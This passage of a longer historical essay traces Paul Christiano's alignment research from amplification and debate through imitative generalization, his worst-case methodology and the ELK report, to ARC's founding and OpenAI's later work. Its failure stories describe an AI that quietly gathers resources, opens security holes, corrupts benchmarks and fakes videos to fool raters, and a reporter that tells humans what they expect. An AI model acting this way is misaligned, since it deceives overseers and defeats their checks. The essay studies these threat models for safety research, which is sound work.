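Christiano also explained why the problem could become dangerous. He imagined a company that made every decision by quickly testing things it could easily measure. It would neglect everything else, so its code would become unmaintainable, it would lose its customers' goodwill and its research would stop. People who relied on AI only for accessible facts might lose to their competitors in the same way.

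Those competitors could include AI systems with goals of their own. Steering towards human flourishing requires knowing one particular fact, whether a plan really leaves people better off, but a harmful system can pursue any long-term goal whose progress it can measure, as long as gaining influence helps achieve it.

Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be a scalable solution on their own. He still thought amplification was by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up, though he saw a significant chance that the eventual solution would look totally different. He did not think the difficulty was specific to amplification, and he knew of no other approach that made progress on it.

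### Searching for a model that people can understand

A month later Christiano published a possible repair, learning the prior. Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, called it imitative generalization when she wrote a simpler explanation. Ordinary training searches for a neural network that fits the data, and people usually cannot read the result. Imitative generalization searches for a text, Z, that people can read and use. In the translation example, Z might be a grammar and dictionary of the unknown language. The search would work as follows:

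1. Propose a candidate Z.
2. Ask people how plausible Z seems before they look at the data. This gives Prior(Z).
3. Give people Z and a foreign sentence, x, and ask how likely a given English translation, y, is. A model, f, learns to predict their answers.
4. Adjust Z to raise the score below, where D is the collection of sentence pairs:

$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z)$$

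The first term favours grammars that people find believable, and the sum favours grammars that lead people to the known translations. Once the search has found the best Z, people use it to translate new sentences, and a model learns to imitate them.

Nobody has to read the whole collection, because each person only works out what Z implies about one sentence. Whatever the search learned from the 134 million pairs is now in the grammar, so the group can look it up there and no longer needs the tree of counts.

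The prior matters because very different rules can fit the same data. In Barnes's example, a network learns to recognise dog breeds from photographs in which every husky is on snow. Both "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a picture with a lot of white in the lower half" fit these photographs. The network may learn the second rule and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. People would find that rule absurd even if they had never seen a husky.

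Christiano knew the idea had problems. A useful Z might be far too long to write down, so he suggested training another model to produce any part of it on request, organised as a tree that people could unpack one step at a time. Amplification or debate would help them use it, so this fix still depended on both methods working. Finding a readable Z might also be much harder than ordinary training, which would make the method uncompetitive. Someone with a grammar book also does not translate as well as someone who has practised for years. Barnes thought the idea had enough serious open questions to be closer to a research proposal than an algorithm.

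Still, Christiano was excited and thought the approach might resolve the problem he had described a month earlier. He wrote that he had expected to need a larger reworking of amplification and debate. He no longer saw a candidate for a fundamental obstruction to them, and said he was more optimistic than when he wrote about inaccessible information.

Irving also examined the idea in a later post, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* sets out to explain some of the issues he raised there. Its author did not consider learning the prior a complete plan for alignment but thought that working through it thoroughly was very instructive.

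### The failure story

By March 2021 Christiano had thought of a way for the repair to fail. In *My research methodology*, he imagines an AI that learns to predict video by modelling the world at the level of atoms. The computer that stores the video is also made of atoms, so the AI can read the video directly from its simulation. It never has to learn which groups of atoms are people, or how atoms relate to anything else people care about.

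Suppose Z describes this simulation, and someone adds a statement, B, that connects atoms to people. The prior changes as follows:

$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z, B) = \log \mathrm{Prior}(Z) + \log \mathrm{Prior}(B \mid Z)$$

The last term cannot be positive, because no probability is greater than 1. B also doesn't improve the predictions, because Z already predicts the video as well as possible. The score is higher without B unless B is certain, so the search leaves it out. People then can't learn from the model whether someone has tampered with the camera, even though it predicts every pixel.

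This removes the basis for Christiano's 2019 hope. He had expected a bridging hypothesis to be worth including because it would help explain facts about people. In the new story, the data are only pixels, and the simulation explains them without any reference to people.

Christiano then checked whether the story made sense and found a contradiction, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of the atoms in a world that includes the computer itself. But the AI could describe parts of the world more roughly and still use concepts that are alien to people, which would raise the same difficulty. He decided that something like this could probably happen. Because he was now using the worst-case method, even a story this exotic was enough reason to go back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

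### What Christiano remembered

Shah asked Christiano why he had taken so long to start work on a different algorithm, and what had changed. He remembered "a bunch of people (including you, probably)" saying early on that translation and reproducing a brilliant flash of insight were hard cases for amplification. He thought the idea of inaccessible information was mostly a clearer and more general version of the same objection.

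Christiano said he could probably always have told some story about how amplification might fail. His optimism may have peaked while he was writing about ALBA, an early version of the plan, and by the time he finished that post he basically had such a story. The earliest discussion of the translation example he remembered was at a workshop, he thought in 2016. At the time he believed the learning might take place inside the HCH tree, and the big open question would then be how to keep that learning aligned. Around the same time he began to think amplification could at best supply an "enlightened prior", a good set of starting beliefs for some further process to update on evidence.

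Until mid-2017, Christiano still found it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes, though he called this a bit of a simplification. He concluded in early 2018 that the program needed more fundamental ingredients. He thought his move to applied work in 2016 was a large part of why his views had stopped changing so quickly. He had also been unsure exactly what an overseer had to know for a system to be safe in the worst case. He had only a vague idea of informed oversight and needed to work through many examples to feel confident about it. He described the more recent posts as largely "catching up in public communications".

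The account of 2016 depends mainly on memory. Shah thought he had seen a comment about translation under one of Christiano's posts from around that year but could not find it, and Christiano was unsure of the workshop's date. Still, the work on informed oversight shows that Christiano was already concerned about what an overseer cannot see. But the art example involves a single hidden fact about how the AI made a picture, and a reader would not have learned from it that dividing up questions cannot recover what a model learns from millions of examples.

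The date of early 2018 has better support. In his exchange with Yudkowsky that March, Christiano already treated informed oversight as unsolved, though he did not call the gap fundamental. The abstract of the October amplification paper, of which he was lead author, does not mention a missing ingredient, though an abstract leaves little room for such doubts.

Three months later, the post on universality said openly that practical versions of amplification and debate needed additional ideas. If Christiano's memory is accurate, it took him about a year to say publicly what he already believed. The delay is believable, because in his April 2021 question session he still described a big gap between the ideas he had written up and those he wanted to write up. His favourite unwritten idea was that "epistemic competitiveness", roughly the need for an overseer's beliefs to keep up with the model's,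 is really important for alignment. He said this idea was central to his thinking.

### Wei Dai's question

In 2020, a reader asked whether the post on inaccessible information meant that Christiano had become more pessimistic. Christiano replied that it did not reflect any new pessimism about amplification or alignment overall. He published learning the prior, a new algorithm, only a month later. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Wei Dai asked why Christiano had denied any new pessimism so shortly before publishing it. Dai wondered whether Christiano had originally counted learning the prior as a form of amplification and had since come to see it as something different.

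Christiano did not address that suggestion. He said the 2020 post was about the same kinds of hard cases as the last part of the universality post, written a year and a half earlier. He had meant to clarify his views rather than announce a change in them.

Both posts describe a model that predicts well using knowledge that an overseer may be unable to extract. In 2019 Christiano hoped that a careful overseer could find the missing connection with reasonable effort, but in 2020 he doubted that amplification and debate could scale on their own, partly because a model's knowledge may depend on trial and error that nobody can repeat for each question.

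Christiano's reply to Shah is a better answer to Dai. In it, he described imitative generalization as a significant simplification of the kind of algorithm he had been considering for a while. If he had already decided that amplification needed an addition and was looking for one, publishing the result need not mean he had become more pessimistic since then. This also fits his 2020 remark that he had been expecting a larger reworking.

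But Christiano's views changed more after mid-2020 than "catching up" suggests. In the post on learning the prior, he no longer saw a candidate for a fundamental obstruction. Eight months later, he had a failure story for the most obvious versions of the idea and was looking for a replacement. He left OpenAI during those months, so the problem was still developing when he began working on theory full time.

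These accounts do not establish who first saw the problem, and the translation example may have come from a critic, a colleague or Christiano himself. Shah named only Christiano among the people he remembered. In the post, Christiano wrote that much of his progress over the previous ten years had been "a personal journey of rediscovering things that other people already knew", or of answering questions that mattered to him because of how he thinks about the subject. He did not say who those people were or which things they had known.

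By his own account, Christiano knew about the translation example for roughly two years before he decided that amplification needed a fundamental addition. He found the objection convincing only after he had worked out for himself what an overseer would have to know.

Christiano also told Shah that his reason for returning to theory was "definitely not" that he now believed the algorithms weren't ready. He said he had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going, and was now returning for a variety of reasons. The open problem therefore explains what he worked on after leaving OpenAI better than it explains why he left.

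## The worst-case standard and the report on eliciting latent knowledge

In March 2021, two months after leaving OpenAI, Christiano published *My research methodology*, which explained the standard he now applied to amplification and its possible successors. He most wanted to prevent "egregious misalignment", his term for an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting their attempts to correct it. Whether most techniques for preventing this would work depended on what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow, which nobody could yet predict well. Christiano wanted an algorithm that would work however those facts turned out.

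### Looking for a story of failure

Christiano describes his work as alternating between thinking of an alignment algorithm and trying to tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or can't compete with unaligned AI. He rejects the algorithm if he can tell even one such story.

His simplest example is training on human feedback, in a set-up much like the one the ELK report later used. An AI predicts a video of the outcome of each plan, people rate the videos, and the AI looks for the plan with the best rating. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, so it chooses a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to fake a video that looks better than any real future.

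Christiano thought this was likely to happen eventually but far from certain. For his purposes, the story only had to be consistent with what he knew about the world, and he tested that by adding detail. For example, the AI might edit some configuration files to open a security hole, then send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If its job was to design a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks for measuring the cluster's performance. If these details had led to a contradiction, he would have dropped the story and kept the algorithm. Amplification failed the same test because its helpers could not reconstruct some knowledge. The simplest versions of imitative generalization also failed it.

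One commenter compared the method to techniques from programming-language research that search for a program by collecting counterexamples. The goal is an algorithm A that is safe in every plausible world w:

$$\exists A \; \forall w : \; \mathrm{Safe}(A, w)$$

Because nobody can check every algorithm against every world, the researcher keeps a short list of worlds where earlier proposals failed, finds an algorithm that is safe in all of them, and looks for a new world where it fails. The researcher then adds that world to the list and searches again.

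If Christiano can't think of a failure story, he makes the algorithm more precise, which makes it easier to attack. If every algorithm looks doomed, he goes back over the stories for hidden contradictions, and may rule some out by adding an explicit assumption about the world. He would count the work as a success if he arrived at a precise algorithm that he still couldn't break, which would then be ready to implement, or if he could combine the failures into a general account of why alignment might be impossible.

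### Why a stricter test might be easier

Christiano admitted that the worst-case standard was much higher and might be impossible to meet. But he thought the work could go faster, because inventing one story of failure is often easier than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice. He could also use simple, extreme cases, since the algorithm has to work even in those. And an algorithm that met the standard would have a good chance of working in practice, so nobody would need to forecast what future AI will look like. In the later report on ELK, Christiano, Cotra and Xu also feared that a method that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, before anyone had time to develop another.

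He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, much higher than he would have ten years earlier. Part of his optimism came from theoretical computer science and mathematics, where he felt that people surprisingly often either solve a problem or find a clear reason why they can't. He said his estimate rested largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and that one of his biggest worries about the method was still whether the task was feasible.

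He didn't think everyone should work this way. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted both kinds of research to proceed in parallel. Even if theory produced a very good algorithm, he expected the applied work to cost orders of magnitude more than the theory.

### Objections and replies

The failure stories feature models that reason in simple ways, such as by simulating physics at a low level or deducing from a fixed list of axioms. An obvious objection is that no real neural network is like this. Christiano agreed that real models would be messier, but he expected them to contain some reasoning of these kinds, and he knew of no alignment proposal that worked because a model was complicated. A method that failed on simple reasoning would probably fail on complex reasoning too.

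A sharper objection concerned Christiano's original wording, which called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure that it should be possible to avoid. One commenter found this a bizarre description of what they both considered the default result of optimising for almost anything, and worried that it would mislead newcomers about how hard Christiano thought the problem was. Christiano reworded the passage but defended the intuition. He argued that if unzipping a malicious file makes a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger, that may be the default for carelessly written software, but correct code should prevent it whatever the facts about file compression. Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, though real bridges rarely do. The reply was that this comparison relies on someone being able to sketch a bridge that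 would stand, and nobody could sketch the equivalent for AI.

Shah liked the method but doubted he could use it. He thought one could object to any algorithm because nobody fully controls what patterns of thought a model learns. Christiano wanted a more detailed story than this, one that describes what kind of model the training produces, why that model does well in training and why it later does something terrible. One can then ask whether training would have favoured a different model. He conceded that deciding when a story has enough detail takes discretion. Shah replied that he didn't yet share the intuitions behind that discretion.

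The standard therefore depends more on personal judgment than it sounds. A critic could give Christiano a story about how an algorithm might fail, but, as with the translation example, only Christiano decided whether that story was reason to reject the algorithm.

Christiano had defended his method by comparing it with cryptography, and Wei Dai asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Christiano answered that when supposedly secure systems fail, theorists could usually have described the attack beforehand, but people had not made security a priority. He suggested SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test. He guessed that either someone already knew of a material weakness in its security proof or an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort. He also thought the comparison might not hold, because the main task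 in alignment is to avoid creating an adversary. He said he might become more pessimistic if someone took him through real cases in which careful analyses had gone wrong in subtle ways.

### Where the standard came from

The worst-case standard most likely came from theoretical computer science. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, introduced Christiano in an interview as having finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, and researchers in that field routinely judge an algorithm by the worst input it could receive. In his post, Christiano compared his stories to the vague "hard cases" that theorists start with, such as a network made of two dense clusters joined by only two links. A theorist can later specify every link in such a network, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world. He thought early cryptography was a closer match, because its founders also began with stories about how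 someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into formal definitions.

In 2018 he had already told Yudkowsky that amplification would need techniques for worst-case performance, though he meant the worst thing a trained agent might do, not yet the worst result that training might plausibly produce. He had also been telling failure stories for some time before the March post made this habit an explicit rule. The story about human feedback comes from an older post of his, and the story about amplification comes from his 2020 writing on inaccessible information.

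MIRI had long urged something similar under the name "security mindset", which means distrusting a system until there is a positive argument that it is safe. One commenter ranked attitudes to alignment on a five-point scale, with Christiano's in the middle and security mindset, as MIRI seemed to advocate it, at the strict end. Christiano saw the strict end as a later stopping point in the same process. He wrote that once a researcher has searched long enough without finding a failure story, they can try to prove that none exists.

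In a footnote to the ELK report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu call their method "related to" the methodology of foreseeable difficulties, which Yudkowsky described in 2015. They say that they are more interested in the day-to-day process of research than in the philosophy behind it and more open to strange counterexamples, and they don't claim that aligning powerful AI requires their method. They see its role as closer to that of proof in mathematics or experiment in the sciences. They acknowledge a resemblance to Yudkowsky's approach but don't say that the idea came from him.

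### The same doubts with a different standard

Christiano and Irving also differed on this standard, and Irving worried less about the gaps in amplification and debate. In his reply to Shah, Christiano attributed this partly to Irving's "more typical perspective" of wanting something good enough to work in practice.

The difference matters most for obfuscated arguments. Christiano's rule rejects a method if a dishonest debater could plausibly build an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Someone looking for a method that is good enough would also want to know how often trained models would produce such arguments, how often judges would fall for them, and whether better training would help. The physics debates had not measured any of this. The same experiments could therefore nearly settle the question for Christiano, while the other founder could still treat obfuscated arguments as a research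 problem.

This account of Irving's thinking comes from Christiano. Christiano's own doubts about the program may also have drawn him to the worst-case standard, since he had them about three years before the standard was published and it takes such doubts seriously. Still, the standard explains why he stopped trying to improve a method that might have worked well enough, which the doubts alone do not.

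### A diamond in a vault

The ELK report applies the method to a single problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe the work as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" invents a case where that strategy fails.

The report's setting is a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. It has so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI can operate it. As in the human-feedback example, the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video people like best, and the video can look just as good even if someone has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The report calls the part of the AI that makes these predictions the "predictor".

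The authors therefore want to add a "reporter", a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train it is on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes they can't follow.

To show how this could fail, the authors suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might keep track of what is at each point in space, while the human thinks in broader terms such as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". Training could then produce either of two reporters:

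- The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model and converts its position into the human's terms.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

The human simulator and the translator give identical answers on the training scenes, because people judge those scenes correctly. If people make any mistakes, the simulator scores better, because it reproduces them. Training therefore never favours the translator. The two give different answers only when a theft is too clever for a human to notice.

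One of the builder's fixes uses the order of the predictor's computations. The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can look up the diamond's position from an earlier step. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late results and for doing a lot of its own computation.

The breaker answers with a careful robber. Before touching the diamond, he rigs the camera to go on showing it in place, and he will steal it only if he is sure that nobody will find out. Once the camera is rigged, the human is certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may or may not take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that the human will think so can answer at this point. It finishes before the honest reporter, so the penalty favors it over the honest one.

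The authors went through several more rounds of this kind without finding a strategy that survived. They did not think they were stuck, because some repairs seemed to defeat the simplest version of the human simulator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Amplification and debate under ideal conditions

Another of the builder's strategies is to use amplification and debate to help people understand more, so that they can label harder scenes correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu generously assume that these techniques produce AI assistants that investigate the world and honestly describe what they find, as far as their abilities allow.

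"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concludes that even this would not be enough. Gradient descent found the predictor's model because it fits the data, whereas the assistants have to extend human knowledge by steps that people can understand, as science does. There is no reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge at the same cost. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with one that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost far more to train. If so, a developer on a competitive budget would end up with a reporter that simulates the best-informed human it can afford, and that reporter would not report a thief who exploited anything beyond that human's knowledge. Imitative generalization might avoid the extra cost, but the model it finds may not represent familiar things like diamonds.

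"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also explains how its authors came to the problem. Christiano had looked for obstacles to debate and amplification, and now considered the most severe to be those that remain even if everything else about the two methods works. A footnote lists nine examples of this earlier thinking, including the write-up on obfuscated arguments. This agrees with his reply to Shah, in which obfuscated arguments were an additional worry, and solving that problem would still have left him with ELK.

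They add that his interest began with the "more ominous" case in which gradient descent produces a capable system with goals of its own, a step his other accounts leave out. That case led him to imitative generalization, as a way to learn what such a system knows without building it, and then to the difficulty of translating its knowledge into human terms. The argument about learned optimizers therefore influenced his choice of problem more than his answers in the April 2021 question session suggest.

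The authors no longer hoped that a stronger overseer would be enough, but they still recommended pushing debate and amplification as far as possible to improve human judgment. In their sketch of a full solution to the problem of giving an AI a safe objective, people assisted by amplification score possible futures, using facts that a solution to ELK would supply.

### Credit for an older problem

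MIRI researchers had worked on the central difficulty for years under the name "ontology identification", the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones so that goals stated in human terms still mean something to the AI. Christiano, Cotra and Xu write that these researchers were interested in ELK long before they themselves were, and that readers who think it important should give them "significant epistemic credit". They say Yudkowsky had discussed essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator. They also treat Wentworth's "pointers problem", the question of what in the world a model's variables refer to, as essentially equivalent to ontology identification.

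"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" claims as its own contributions a more precise statement of the problem, a focus on models trained by gradient descent, and a restriction to plain questions such as whether the diamond is in the room. MIRI had often been interested in harder cases, in which an AI changes the world so much that human concepts no longer clearly apply.

This is the most explicit credit Christiano gave to outsiders in connection with the turn. It is striking because in 2018 he had told Yudkowsky that MIRI's foundational research looked like a way of putting off the key difficulties. But the credit is for seeing the problem first. The authors don't say that MIRI's objections to amplification led Christiano to the problem, and they describe him as reaching it through imitative generalization. He may have recognised the value of MIRI's question only after his own work had brought him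 to it.

### The prize

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to join the game. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy submitted by 15 February. An entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need to find a new one. ARC thought many people could contribute because it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies. It also saw the contest as a good way for people to learn how it approached research.

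Twenty-five people had sent in 30 distinct proposals by mid-January, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, and eight of those people shared $70,000. Over the whole contest, the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The main prizes therefore averaged about $7,800, and none came near the advertised maximum.

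The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered the prize entries with new counterexamples. Some contestants had tried to expose the human simulator through additional tasks that involve predicting what humans will say. ARC replied in *ELK prize results* that training might produce a scrambled human simulator, which does badly on those tasks and is too hard to unscramble to be useful to anyone else. Christiano also wrote a post about approaches based on suggestions from John Maxwell and three others, giving one or two counterexamples to each.

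There is little sign that any entry changed ARC's approach, and the rules made that unlikely. A proposal could win even if ARC broke it, as long as ARC had to find a new way to do so. The contest also reversed the usual roles, with outsiders making proposals and ARC criticising them. Nobody could win by arguing that ELK was the wrong problem or that the worst case was the wrong standard. ARC had meanwhile made the worst-case standard part of its recruitment, telling applicants in *ARC is hiring* that it wanted strategies that would keep working however far machine learning was scaled up.

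In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, someone who had won a prize for an earlier idea estimated that they would have been about half as likely to think of it without a comment by Scott Viteri. They suggested that ARC give him a quarter of the prize money, and believed that it had done so.

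## The departures from OpenAI and the founding of the Alignment Research Center

Irving left OpenAI in 2019, and Christiano took over as manager of the alignment team. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, who had co-written the original papers on both amplification and debate, was leaving. A group of colleagues left around the same time and founded Anthropic with him, an AI company that now competes with OpenAI. Christiano, the last of the three who had written the 2018 debate paper at OpenAI, left at the end of January 2021 to work on his own.

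Christiano gave reasons for leaving other than giving up on the program, and his old team kept using parts of amplification for years, though the dates of the departures could suggest that the founders had given up on it.

### The team before the departures

Christiano's team described its work in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, a notice from about the autumn of 2020. The team's seven people worked on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had recently started selling access to. About 20% of the team's effort went into applying basic alignment methods to that product. Another 60% went into tasks too hard for people to evaluate, in particular training models to summarise more text than the human trainers had time to read. The last 20% covered the debates between people and conceptual research on areas nobody knew how to oversee.

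According to the notice, the biggest open problem was whether and how human overseers could use the "knowledge" a model picks up in training, but the team spent less than a fifth of its time on it. This is essentially the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, on which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its report a year later.

The hiring notice also quoted Yudkowsky's praise for one of the team's papers. In the comments, a team member added that Yudkowsky still thought the team was "pretty doomed", because he believed its whole agenda only moved the hardest difficulties into the vague part of the plan.

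### Christiano's reasons for leaving

In the April 2021 question session, someone asked Christiano why several people had left OpenAI at about the same time. He said he had left largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He had generally expected to return to that work eventually and thought OpenAI was not the best place for it. He would probably have moved earlier if Irving's departure had not left him managing the team.

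The other founder's departure therefore seems to have delayed Christiano's return to theory. The delay was at most the time between their departures, which was between one and two years. Christiano still did theory in that time, publishing his posts on inaccessible information and learning the prior in mid-2020.

Christiano was reluctant to speak for the others who left, but said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left when they did. Many of the people he talked with at OpenAI had gone, so he had less reason to stay and more to gain from talking to people elsewhere. This probably mattered a good deal to him. He said in the same session that he mostly heard about new research by word of mouth, and that talking with other researchers one to one was far more valuable than publishing for a general audience. He had discussed his doubts about amplification mostly with Irving,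 who had already left.

The departures had also changed OpenAI's other safety work. Christiano felt this made it an unusually good time to change who managed his own team, though he admitted this might have been a rationalisation.

Christiano had spent much of his time at OpenAI trying to get applied alignment work started. One of the two achievements he was proudest of was making learning from human feedback more practical and getting people at the company excited about it. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do such work. He thought that even if alignment was not especially hard, there was a reasonable chance that AI would go badly because developers did a poor job under pressure. He considered experienced applied teams the best protection he knew of against this, and thought they would also be needed to put any big new idea into practice.

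Christiano had a reason to be polite about OpenAI, since he hoped companies like it would adopt ARC's ideas, but he gave much the same account in a later interview with TIME. He said he had done four years of empirical research largely because the field was underdeveloped and he could help it get going, although theory suited him better. The founding of Anthropic affected the timing, but "definitely the biggest thing was wanting to return to theoretical research". A lesser reason was that he thought outside pressure on AI companies would be important, and that some of the people applying it should not look like partisans of a company.

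### What his answer to Shah rules out

In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano had denied that he was returning to theory because the algorithms weren't ready. His denial rules out the simple explanation that a critic or an experiment convinced him amplification was inadequate and he resigned to find something better. The dates also count against it, because he stayed at OpenAI for about three years after concluding that the program needed something more.

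Christiano's answer addresses why he changed jobs, but not why he then chose this particular problem. The gap he had found in amplification explains that choice better. He had other problems to choose from. In the question session, he named two neglected areas of research on making models robust, including theoretical work on verifying neural networks, and said he was not working on either.

He also left open whether he had made the right decision. He told Shah that plenty of people he knew thought it had been unreasonable for him to start applied work in 2016, when so much of the theory was unsettled, and that it would be unreasonable to return to theory now.

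### What changed when he left

Christiano announced ARC in April 2021, having spent the three months since leaving OpenAI on planning, theory and time off. He expected to hire perhaps two researchers that year, probably people who wanted to do his kind of theory. But he said that working alone for a while might change his mind about how promising theory was, and he might then hire for something else first.

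ARC initially aimed to find an algorithm, or at least some of the ideas for one, that would work well in practice and that AI companies could adopt immediately. ARC would then publish it, advise companies and the people pressuring them, and help implement it. Christiano thought that even if companies were slow to adopt it, alignment researchers would be better off with a proposal they could all support.

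There is little evidence that leaving OpenAI gave Christiano new ideas. His team had named the problem before the departures, and while still at OpenAI he had proposed imitative generalization, whose weaknesses led him to ELK. The move may have made the worst-case method easier to adopt, though this is a guess, since Christiano did not make the connection. OpenAI's hiring notice describes successful ideas moving from concept to prototype to product, whereas at ARC he could spend months on failures that no existing model was capable of.

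There is better evidence that leaving gave him more time for theory. At OpenAI he managed a team that had the equivalent of 1.4 people working on conceptual research and human debates combined, while at ARC he could work on theory full time. In his reply to Shah, he said that if he had still been doing applied work, they might have had a similar conversation "in a while" about his next algorithm, but that he expected the next one to take much less time now that he was concentrating on theory. The ELK report appeared less than eleven months after he left.

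He said he had kept up with other research less well since leaving OpenAI. He still saw some value in the earlier program. When asked which safety research would help if AI suddenly became dangerous, he said AI companies would probably train models on the best human evaluations they could get. He thought the existing discussion of debate and amplification would have a moderate positive effect on how well the companies used AI to help with those evaluations.

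### Summarising books in pieces

Jan Leike took over the team. He had worked at DeepMind for four years before joining OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). He was lead author on the 2018 DeepMind paper that had raised the question of whether debate would work beyond claims that are easy to check. That paper proposed recursive reward modelling, a related method in which people use AI assistants to evaluate a more capable AI, and train those assistants in the same way.

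The team's main project continued after the change of manager. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) lists both Leike and Christiano as managers. Its system cuts a novel into passages and summarises each one, then repeatedly joins the summaries and summarises the result until one remains. Each step shortens the text by a factor of five to ten, so three steps at a factor of ten reduce 200,000 words to 200.

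People first wrote example summaries for a version of GPT-3 to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and further training rewarded the kind they preferred. To judge a summary of a whole book, they needed to read only the shorter summaries it was based on. Without this division, someone would have had to read the book for each judgment, at more than 50 times the cost.

The team tested the system on the 40 most popular books published in 2020, which were too new to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a seven-point scale. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. Its summaries were much worse than the human ones on average, and they often read like lists of events.

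The higher levels of the tree were the hardest to train. Training only on the opening part of each book, with a single layer of combined summaries, worked about as well as training on the whole tree. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggested that this happened because mistakes build up from one level to the next, and because each model works from summaries written by a different model. The result is discouraging for amplification, which depends on each round of training improving on the last, but it is far from decisive because the team chose the order of training as it went along.

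Some mistakes came from dividing the book into passages. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A slow build-up of love or resentment can also disappear if each sign of it is too small to include in a chapter summary. This resembles the thinly spread evidence in the translation example. However, a person can recover what the summaries missed by reading the novel, so the experiment did not involve knowledge that only a machine has.

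Wu and colleagues called their method a specific form of iterated amplification, but it lacked two important parts. A fixed rule divided the text, so neither a person nor a model had to choose the subquestions. The team also never trained a single model to summarise a whole book in one step. Such a model would have needed to take in far more text at once and would have saved little computation. They cited Ought for the view that nobody yet knew how many real tasks people could divide up.

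### Models that criticise answers

The team's next method was closer to debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. Leike was a co-author, as was Ouyang, who had also worked on the physics debates and the book project. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The increase was about as large when the summaries were deliberately misleading.

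The task was fairly easy, since people could do it unaided in about ten minutes. The researchers also had no independent way to tell which criticisms were right, and they warned that a misleading criticism of a good answer might look just like a good criticism of a bad one.

They then asked whether a model could explain every flaw it was able to detect. To measure this, they had the model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in different ways:

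1. The model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one it rated better.
2. The model wrote a criticism of each answer, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious one.

If the first procedure picks better answers than the second, the model can detect problems that it does not put into words. The first procedure did better on the summaries, by about the same margin in small and large models. The second did better on some artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers.

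A model can detect a flaw it can't explain if it relies on indirect clues. For example, it might recognise a summary's writer by their style and have learned that this person often makes mistakes. It would then be right to mark the summary as probably flawed without having found a particular error. Barnes's debater was in a similar position with energy arguments.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not deal with cases where a model "cannot put into words what the problem is". They cited the ELK report and agreed that this might be a core difficulty of alignment. The team that stayed at OpenAI therefore knew about the problem Christiano had left to work on. It continued its work and treated the problem as a gap to measure and reduce.

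By this point, most of amplification's original structure was gone. Models still helped people judge other models, but the new method did not divide a question into a tree of smaller ones. Using critics to help train better critics was suggested as future work. Both papers continued the applied work that had taken up 60% of the team's effort in 2020, while Christiano, at ARC, pursued the biggest open problem.

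This shows that the program could continue without its founders, but it does not reliably show what Christiano would have done if he had stayed, because the people who remained had chosen jobs in applied research and their new manager had brought his own method.

### Superalignment and after

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which also circulated as *OpenAI's alignment plans*, sets out a plan to train models on human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other models, and eventually have them do alignment research. OpenAI wanted to use debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling for the second of these steps. The statement says that the company probably needed no fundamentally new ideas to build a system good enough to advance alignment research.

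This conflicts with Christiano's doubts about amplification less than it seems to, because OpenAI had set itself a smaller task. Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that his team only wanted to align a system that could make more progress on alignment problems than people could, not to solve all of those problems itself. A method with known gaps might be good enough for that, but it would not meet Christiano's worst-case standard.

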